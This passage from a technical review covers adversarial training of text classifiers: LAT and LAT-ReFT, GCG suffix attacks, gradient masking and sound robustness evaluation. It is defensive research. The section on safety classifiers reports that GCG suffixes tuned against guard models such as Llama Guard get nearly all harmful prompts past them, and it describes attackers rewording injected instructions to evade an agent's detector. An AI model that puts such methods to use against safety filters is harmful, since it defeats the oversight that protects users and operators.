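On EnronSpam, LAT still prevented most of the errors, but R2D2's 18-point lead is more than three standard errors. On PasswordMatch, GCG flipped every pair that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, and LAT barely changed that. (The clean accuracy of 92 percent is odd, because the paper also reports 100 percent for the undefended classifier on a much larger validation set.)

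He and colleagues attribute the failure to the suffix's length relative to the prompt. Ten appended tokens make up 33 to 45 percent of an attacked password prompt, but at most about 9 percent of an attacked review. They suggest that LAT in general transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt.

That can't be the whole explanation. The emails in EnronSpam went through the same length filter as the reviews, and LAT did worse than R2D2 there too. Random suffixes on PasswordMatch are as long as GCG's, yet LAT cut their success rate from 92 to 51 percent. A variant of LAT that takes less compute, from the same paper, cut GCG's success rate to 52 percent with prompts and suffixes of the same length.

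The position of the perturbation may matter more. LAT perturbed the hidden states of the last 20 tokens, which are a small part of a film review but the whole of a password prompt, including both passwords. If the perturbation budget is large enough, the adversary can make the hidden states of two matching passwords differ, which changes the correct label. Training the classifier to answer "granted" anyway then weakens the comparison that the task requires.

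The LAT classifier may also never have learned that the task includes ignoring text after the password. The original PasswordMatch prompt includes about 50 words of instructions to ignore anything after the user's password, which can't fit in a prompt of 12 to 20 tokens. Without those instructions, "Herodotus" followed by ten stray tokens is arguably not the same password as "Herodotus". R2D2 trains on labelled examples with suffixes, which show that the extra tokens don't count, but LAT trains only on clean pairs, which don't show whether they count.

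R2D2's 4 percent may also make it look more robust than it is, because a classifier trained on attacks against the same 100 pairs could memorise the answers. Memorisation is probably not the main reason for the low rate, since Howe and colleagues evaluated on separate texts and still got low rates from this kind of training.

Three changes to the experiment would help to tell these explanations apart: using suffixes of one to ten tokens, restoring the instruction to ignore what follows the password, and keeping the adversary away from the passwords. The paper reports none of these, nor does it specify which layer and budget LAT used on these two tasks. If the team reused the settings from film reviews, LAT may just have been badly tuned.

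### Correcting hidden states instead of retraining the network

Most of the paper by He and colleagues is about making LAT cheaper. Their variant, LAT-ReFT, leaves the fine-tuned classifier's weights alone and adds a small trainable correction at one hidden layer. ReFT is short for representation fine-tuning, an existing method for adapting language models. The correction replaces each hidden state $h$ in a window at the end of the text with

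$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The 64 rows of the matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and $Rh$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along them. The correction replaces these coordinates with $Wh+b$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. On Llama, $R$, $W$ and $b$ together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 0.0066 percent of the model's weights.

In the worked example, where the head has weights $w=(2,-1)$, a correction with a single direction along $w$ would receive a coordinate of 0.67 for the clean text and 0.17 after the worst-case shift. It can't reset every text to 0.67, because a negative review needs a negative coordinate. Multiplying the coordinate by four would lower the loss but never change the predicted class. To undo a shift that has pushed the text across the boundary, the correction must compute the right value from the other entries of $h$,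 which is possible only if they still contain the information needed.

One training step goes like this:

1. Run the text through the classifier with the correction in place and compute the clean loss.
2. Run eight PGD steps on a pruned copy of the classifier to find a damaging shift at the chosen hidden layer.
3. Apply that shift to the full classifier and compute the loss again.
4. Add the two losses and update only $R$, $W$ and $b$.

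The pruned copy lacks a quarter of the neurons in the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. To choose which neurons to keep, He and colleagues run a small set of clean texts through the classifier, multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and add up the absolute values. They keep the neurons with the highest totals, which are active and affect the loss.

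This choice strongly affected robustness. On film reviews with Pythia, GCG succeeded 26 percent of the time when training used the full model for its search, and 33 percent with the pruned copy. Removing a random quarter of the neurons instead raised the success rate to 95 percent, hardly better than no defence, and removing half of them by score raised it to 89 percent. When the wrong neurons are removed, the search apparently finds shifts that have little effect on the full model, so training against them gives it little protection.

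| Model and task | GCG ASR, LAT (%) | GCG ASR, LAT-ReFT (%) | Random-token ASR, LAT (%) | Random-token ASR, LAT-ReFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | 2 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen, IMDB | 10 | 26 | 6 | 38 |
| Pythia, IMDB | 14 | 33 | 1 | 14 |
| Pythia, EnronSpam | 29 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Pythia, PasswordMatch | 88 | 52 | 51 | 52 |

On film reviews, the variant is clearly less robust than full LAT. But it needs 16 to 41 percent less computation per text, and it cut peak memory use by more than half, from 25 to 11 gigabytes on Pythia and from 56 to 15 gigabytes on Qwen.

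On the other two tasks it beat full LAT under GCG, which is surprising for a method that trains so few parameters. On EnronSpam, the pruned copy gave better protection than the full model, 8 percent against 26. He and colleagues think pruning may have removed neurons irrelevant to the task and left a cleaner search direction. Tuning is at least as likely an explanation, since the variant used a different layer for each task on Pythia (layer 4 for reviews, 12 for spam and 18 for passwords). Freezing the weights may also have helped on PasswordMatch, because training then can't damage the layers that compare the two passwords.

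Corrections with more directions resisted attacks better. With Llama on film reviews, GCG succeeded 94 percent of the time against a correction with 4 directions, 87 percent with 16, 56 percent with 32 and 15 percent with 64. Clean accuracy was 97 or 98 percent in every case, so clean accuracy doesn't show whether a correction is large enough to resist attacks. If robustness needs this much more capacity than accuracy does, CAT's small LoRA matrices may also have limited its robustness. However, LoRA trains about 84 times as many parameters as LAT-ReFT on Llama, and CAT was more robust than LAT-ReFT on both Llama and Pythia.

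### Why correcting the last token isn't enough

The classification head reads only the last token's hidden state, so it might seem sufficient to correct that one vector. The first theorem of He and colleagues explains why it usually isn't. Suppose the adversary shifts the hidden states of the last $k$ tokens by $\Delta_t$, and the correction restores the last token, $T$, to within $\varepsilon_T$ of its clean value. In the next layer, attention draws on the other tokens again. The last token's attention output $\hat o_T$ then differs from its clean value $o_T$ by at least

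$$\|\hat o_T-o_T\|\;\ge\;\Big\|\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1}\alpha_{T,t}W_V\Delta_t\Big\|-E_{\text{attn}}-E_T.$$

The sum is the contribution of the uncorrected tokens, each weighted by the last token's attention to it, $\alpha_{T,t}$. $E_{\text{attn}}$ accounts for changes in the attention weights, and $E_T$ for the imperfect correction of the last token.

For example, if nine uncorrected tokens each have a shift of length 1 in the same direction, each receives 5 percent of the attention, and $W_V$ preserves lengths, the weighted sum of their shifts has length 0.45. Nearly half of one token's shift then returns to the last position one layer after a perfect repair, unless the changes in attention offset it.

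If $E_{\text{attn}}$ is large, the right-hand side can be negative, which makes the bound trivial. A corollary shows that the leak must grow with the attack if the shifts point in a common direction and act more strongly through the vectors that attention averages than through the attention weights.

The second theorem covers a correction applied to a whole window of $L$ tokens. If it brings every hidden state in the window to within $\varepsilon_{\text{LAT}}$ of its clean value, and the attack stays inside the window, then

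$$\|\hat o_T-o_T\|\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{LAT}}\big(B_V+M_VL_\alpha(B_Q+L\,B_K)\big).$$

The $B$ terms limit the size of the attention matrices, $M_V$ limits the vectors being averaged, and $L_\alpha$ measures how quickly the attention weights respond to a change. A perfect correction makes the right-hand side zero.

The theorem assumes that the correction works at every position, which is the hardest part to achieve. Training doesn't optimise for this directly, because it minimises the classification loss rather than the distance to the clean hidden states. The theorem also treats the attack as a shift of existing tokens, but an appended token has no clean hidden state to restore. The two theorems do support using a window rather than a single token.

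Experiments on Pythia gave similar results. With the correction at layer 12, widening the window from 1 to 20 tokens cut GCG's success rate on film reviews from 61 to 26 percent and left clean accuracy unchanged. The random attack's success rate was low at every width. The classifier was much easier to attack with the correction at a late layer than at an early or middle one. He and colleagues point out that by then the perturbation has spread through many layers, so a small correction can do little to remove it.

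### Tokens added elsewhere in the text

A defence trained on the end of a text might fail if the attacker inserts tokens at the beginning. He et al. tested this for LAT-ReFT on Pythia and film reviews, but not for full LAT.

| Position of the ten tokens | GCG ASR, no defence (%) | GCG ASR, LAT-ReFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End | 97 | 26 |
| 90 percent of the way through | 58 | 34 |
| Beginning | 26 | 24 |

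The protection partly extended to tokens inserted near the end of the input. It made no measurable difference for tokens inserted at the beginning, where the undefended classifier was already hard to fool. Tokens at the start can influence the classification head only through attention.

Training on attacked texts has the same limitation. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers on spam with suffixes from GCG, then tested them with the tokens inserted elsewhere in the text. Large classifiers kept most of their robustness when the tokens were inserted 90 percent of the way through, and small ones kept less. No classifier reliably withstood tokens placed at the beginning.

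### Safety classifiers

Robust text classifiers are needed in practice mainly to moderate content and detect malicious instructions. An undefended classifier offers little resistance to an attacker who has its weights. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested three guard models, classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, on 50 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes. When GCG targeted only the chatbot behind the guard, Llama Guard 3 caught all of the prompts, Llama Guard 4 caught 92 percent, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 61 percent. When GCG also worked to lower the guard's own score, with 200 steps per prompt, Llama Guard 3 caught 2 percent and the other two caught none.

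No published study appears to have trained such a classifier with LAT at an intermediate layer. Furniturewala and Zubiaga instead switched off one attention head in Llama Guard 2, without retraining the model. This restored 37.3 points of accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements and lowered accuracy on clean ones by at most 0.6 points. The attacked texts again came from a search against the original model.

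The closest relative of LAT in this area is a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email so that an AI agent will follow them. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, classify each sentence $s_j$ of a document $s$ by the vector

$$x_j=\big[\,\phi(s_j)\,;\;\phi(q,s)-\phi(q,s_{-j})\,\big],$$

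where $\phi$ is a text encoder, $q$ is the user's request, and $s_{-j}$ is the document without the sentence. The second half measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole. An order to send money stands out more in a restaurant review than in a payment reminder.

They hardened the detector in two ways. The first uses PGD to perturb $x_j$ itself. This resembles LAT after the encoder's last layer, except that it trains only the small classifier above the perturbation. The second trains the detector on a language model's paraphrases of malicious sentences, which are not designed to fool the detector. A parameter sets the proportion of adversarial examples, so a developer can balance the agent's usefulness against security.

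Liu and colleagues then let attackers repeatedly rewrite their instructions to get past the defence, which the suffix experiments had not tested. Training on shifted vectors helped, but training on paraphrases generally helped somewhat more, even though the paraphrases had not been optimised against the detector. One likely reason is that PGD can move the two halves of $x_j$ independently, whereas rewording a sentence changes both at once. PGD then uses part of its budget on combinations that no sentence produces, while even a crude paraphrase is text that an attacker could send.

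## Telling real robustness from a failed attack

An attack success rate (ASR) can fall because training has removed the adversarial examples or because the attack no longer finds them. Text attacks are guided by the classifier's gradient or by how its output changes after each edit. A defence that only disturbs these signals lowers the ASR without correcting the classifier's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, the term used for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

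### How extreme confidence hides the important words

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that the same thing can happen to a text classifier that is far too confident or far too unsure in its predictions. TextFooler ranks words by how much the probability of the correct label falls when each is removed, so it can't identify which words matter if the probability barely changes.

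The probabilities come from the classifier's raw scores for the labels, called logits. Dividing the logits $l$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax makes the classifier more or less confident:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and one above 1 pushes them towards an even split. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels don't change.

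The table applies this to the review sentence about contrived situations, using invented margins. The margin is the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive".

| Text | Margin | P(negative), T = 1 | P(negative), T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 3.5 | 0.971 | 1.0000000 |
| Without "characters" | 3.3 | 0.964 | 1.0000000 |
| Without "contrived" | 1.8 | 0.858 | 1.0000000 |
| After TextFooler's substitutions | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.018 |

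At ordinary confidence, deleting "contrived" lowers the probability by 0.113 and deleting "characters" lowers it by 0.007, so the attack starts with "contrived". At extreme confidence, the three inputs that keep the original verdict all show the same probability. Exact arithmetic would preserve the order of the words, because the probability still rises with the margin, but a 32-bit number can't represent anything between 0.99999994 and 1, so all three values round to 1. The adversarial example in the last row fools both versions, but the attack on the overconfident version has no differences in probability to guide it there.

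Raina and colleagues made a classifier overconfident and compared the word rankings that attacks computed from it before and after the change. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for the synonym attack PWWS.

Very low confidence has a similar effect. One of their classifiers had an average confidence of 50.00007 percent on clean texts. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 50 percent are about 0.000006 percentage points apart, so there are only about a dozen distinguishable values between 50 percent and that average.

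### What rescaling did to the apparent gains

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the masking. The simplest way is to choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on some labelled clean texts, attack the rescaled classifier, and then send the altered texts to the original classifier. This works because both classifiers assign the same label to any given text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) likewise observes that applying a single temperature to classifiers that screen chatbot prompts, with the threshold kept at 0.5, does not change any verdict on a paraphrase.

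Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa-base with short film reviews. They tried PGD on the embeddings, FreeLB, and DDi-AT, which combines the gradients from several worst-case embedding shifts. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The DeepWordBug attack changes characters.

| Training | Average confidence | TextFooler, original scores | TextFooler, rescaled | DeepWordBug, original scores | DeepWordBug, rescaled |
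|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, then a very low temperature | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary, normalised updates | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| PGD on embeddings | 97.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| PGD, normalised updates | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| FreeLB | – | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

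The classifiers in the first and second rows give exactly the same labels, but the second appeared three times as robust to TextFooler. On AG News, the same trick raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6 to 84.8 percent.

Nobody had set out to make DDi-AT overconfident. The cause was a detail of the implementation: it rescales the gradient for the weights to the same length at every update. A batch that the network already classifies well then counts as much as one it gets wrong, which probably keeps driving the logits apart. Ordinary training with this one change, and no adversary at all, seemed to more than double accuracy under attack. (PGD also normalises a gradient, but that is the gradient for the shift.)

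Without normalised updates, embedding-space training produced small but real gains, about 2 points against TextFooler and 4 to 6 against DeepWordBug, which remained after rescaling.

Rescaling can itself go wrong. Fitting the temperature on clean texts barely changed the underconfident classifier, whose average confidence was still 50.00004 percent afterwards. Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did most damage, which lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2 to 22.0 percent. Platt scaling, another recalibration method, raised the same classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0 to 70.3 percent, so a badly fitted correction can make a classifier look even more robust than it is. It is safer to attack at several temperatures and keep the lowest accuracy.

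Another test attacked the defended model without using its scores, by reusing texts that had fooled the ordinary classifier. DDi-AT correctly labelled 52.5 percent of the reused TextFooler texts, compared with 18.4 percent when TextFooler attacked the rescaled model directly. Masked scores can't interfere with reused texts, but reusing texts is a weak attack.

### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues propose dividing the logits by a large number during training but not afterwards. They used a training temperature of 200 with normalised updates and no adversary. Measured after rescaling, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.8 percent under TextFooler and from 21.1 to 35.2 percent under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Adding the high temperature to *FreeLB* raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.5 to 25.2 percent. This is a real improvement, but TextFooler still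 flips about 69 percent of the reviews that the model trained without an adversary gets right.

They suggest that the network has to push the logits further apart to compensate for the temperature, which puts texts further from the boundary, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Larger logits alone can't be the reason, since multiplying all of them by the same number changes no label. The temperature also changes which texts influence training most. At $T=1$, a text with a margin of 3.5 has about one-seventeenth of the influence of a text on the boundary. At $T=200$, the two have almost equal influence, so texts that are already classified correctly continue to affect training.

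*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) later reported very large robustness gains on images from training at high temperatures, tested against untargeted gradient-based attacks. These attacks are the most likely to fail just because large logits mask the gradient, so the gains measured on text after rescaling the logits are better evidence of real robustness.

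### Random noise while the classifier is in use

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvFooler, a defence that deliberately obscures how much each word affects the classifier's output. It needs no training. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the hidden states every time the classifier processes a text, so an attacker who deletes a word sees the combined effect of the deletion and the noise.

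For small noise of variance $\nu$, the measured importance of a word is approximately its true importance plus a random error with mean zero and variance

$$\nu\left(\|\nabla_h g_y(h)\|_2^2+\|\nabla_{h'} g_y(h')\|_2^2\right),$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden representations with and without the word, and $g_y$ is the score for the correct label. (The paper prints the norms without the squares, apparently by mistake.) The defender raises $\nu$ until clean accuracy starts to suffer.

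The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack in percent. In the last column, the attacker repeats queries and averages the answers, and is allowed ten times as many queries as in the other columns.

| Collection and attack | No defence | AdvFooler | FreeLB | Both | AdvFooler, averaging attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 63.2 | 41.0 |
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 62.5 | 40.5 |
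| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 28.9 | 50.3 | 41.2 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 49.6 | 38.6 |

The gains from noise and from *FreeLB* roughly add up on AG News. On IMDB they overlap, and against TextFooler the combination is only about one point better than noise alone, but 21 points better than *FreeLB* alone.

Averaging works because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats. Suppose the true importance of two words differs by 0.1 and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ranking the words by one measurement each gives the wrong order 24 percent of the time, and averaging ten measurements of each reduces this to about 1 percent.

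Averaging takes ten times as many queries. When Hoang and colleagues kept the original query limit, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose to 70.2 percent because the attack ran out of queries. With ten times the limit, averaging removed about two-thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News. On IMDB it removed only about a fifth of the gain against TextFooler and a ninth against TextBugger. They don't report the averaging attack against AdvFooler combined with *FreeLB*, so the 63.2 percent may also fall under averaging.

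An attacker who has the weights can switch the noise off. In the paper's test on AG News with HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, accuracy was 37.7 percent without a defence and 60.8 percent when the attacker's copy contained the noise. It fell to 48.3 percent when the attacker searched the noiseless network and then sent the resulting texts to the noisy one. More than half of the gain therefore came from the noise disrupting the attacker's search. The rest may come from the noise pushing back texts that had only just crossed the decision boundary.

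AdvFooler gives some real protection to a company that limits how many queries each user can make, but its reported figures are only weak evidence of how many adversarial examples exist.

### What a claim about LAT has to rule out

Latent adversarial training (LAT) can also make a classifier overconfident, because under a fixed perturbation budget the model can lower its training loss by enlarging its hidden states. In the worked example, doubling them raises the probability of the correct label from 0.82 to 0.95. The true ASR stays the same, but the measured ASR can fall if the hidden states grow enough. Low numerical precision makes this easier. He and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama classifier in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. An attack that compared candidates at that precision would be unable to rank them at quite ordinary levels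 of confidence. Evaluators should therefore run the attack at several temperatures and count the errors that the resulting texts cause in the original classifier.

The attack also needs enough steps. Tamber and colleagues tested their adversarially trained search model with two attacks. The smaller one kept 8 candidate texts for at most 128 steps, and the larger one kept 16 for up to 512. The model looked far more robust to the smaller attack. The evaluator should keep increasing the budget until the ASR levels off.

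Restarts from new random suffixes also help distinguish a model with a few vulnerable texts from an attack that rarely succeeds on any text. An ASR of 2 percent from one start per text could mean that 2 texts in 100 are vulnerable, or that every text is vulnerable and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. In the second case, 50 independent restarts would break 64 percent of the texts.

A classifier may resist standard attacks but fail against one designed for its defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes tests without such adaptive attacks as being of very limited use. If a LAT classifier was trained with shifts to the hidden representations of the last 20 tokens, an attacker could append 40 tokens or edit the words just before those 20. The attacker could also search for text that moves the hidden representation by more than $\varepsilon$, because training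 never included shifts that large.

*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several attacks and counting a text as broken if any of them succeeds. For LAT on Qwen, random tokens broke 6 percent of reviews and GCG broke 10 percent, so the combined rate is between 10 and 16 percent.

Comparing the attacks with each other can also reveal masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong warning sign. LAT-ReFT, the variant by He and colleagues that needs less compute, fits this pattern on Qwen. Random tokens succeeded on 38 percent of reviews and GCG on 26 percent, although GCG tried up to 1,280 candidates per text and the random attack at most 500. He and colleagues suspect that random suffixes exploit a bias towards the label "positive" that GCG doesn't fully expose. Another possible reason is that GCG changes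 one token per round, while the random attack replaces all ten at once. With full LAT, random tokens didn't outperform GCG on any model.

Some of the attacks should be of a kind not used in training. When Raina and colleagues trained on texts from DeepWordBug, accuracy rose by 17 points against DeepWordBug but only by 3 to 6 points against the three word-level attacks.

Testing whether the worst-case search contributes anything requires a comparison with training on random perturbations, because random perturbations produced most of the gain in Kitada and Iyatomi's experiments on attention.

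Researchers should try the same number of settings for every method, because a method with more trials has more chances to score well by luck. They should choose among those settings using texts that aren't in the final test.

Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much of a difference in results is due to chance. For one DDi-AT configuration, Raina and colleagues report an accuracy of 50.6 ± 21.2 percent under the PWWS attack, which fell to 28.1 ± 2.1 percent after rescaling. Most of the variation between runs came from how much each network's weaknesses were hidden from the attack, so a single high-scoring run could have been mistaken for a large improvement in robustness.

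### Why resisting hidden-layer attacks is not enough

Testing a LAT classifier with the attack it trained on, PGD at the hidden layer, would take much less compute, but it would only measure the loss within $\varepsilon$ of the original hidden state. A changed word or an added suffix can move the state further than that.

The result also depends on scale. The hidden state in the worked example lies 0.67 from the boundary, so a shift of length 0.7 can flip the prediction. Doubling the scale increases the distance to 1.34, so the same attack fails, although the classifier makes the same errors on real texts. Masked gradients can also defeat PGD at a hidden layer, just as they defeat a search over words.

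A classifier that fails when its hidden layers are attacked may still be robust to text attacks, because there may be no text that produces the damaging hidden state. Casper and colleagues tested their classifiers on real passages instead.

### Which checks the LAT studies made

Two published studies train text classifiers with LAT at an intermediate layer and attack them with text. The table covers their main experiments and appendices.

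| Check | Casper and colleagues, injury classifier | He and colleagues, suffix attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated confidence | Not needed for their measure | Not reported |
| More steps and restarts | No search against the trained classifiers | Ten rounds of GCG, no restarts reported |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | No | Partly: new GCG searches, but none designed around LAT |
| Attack types absent from training | Yes | Yes, but the trained window matched the attack's position |
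| Random-perturbation control | Yes, with the same norm | No |
| Equal tuning | Several budgets for each method, but a choice of layer only for LAT | Sweep for LAT, one setting described for the embedding method |
| Several seeds | Three runs per layer in the layer comparison | Not reported |

Masking can't explain the injury-classifier result, because the attack passages were fixed in advance and ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which a temperature doesn't change. But a fresh search might find far more errors, which was also the weakness of testing DDi-AT on borrowed texts.

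He and colleagues did run a fresh search, so gradient masking remains possible in their results. The low success rate of random tokens is some evidence against it, because that attack doesn't need gradients to succeed. He and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks and larger attack budgets to future work, neither of which would require training new classifiers. Running GCG for 128 rounds on the same 100 reviews would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations on Llama, slightly less than their R2D2 training run. Repeating it on rescaled logits would take that many operations again for each temperature.
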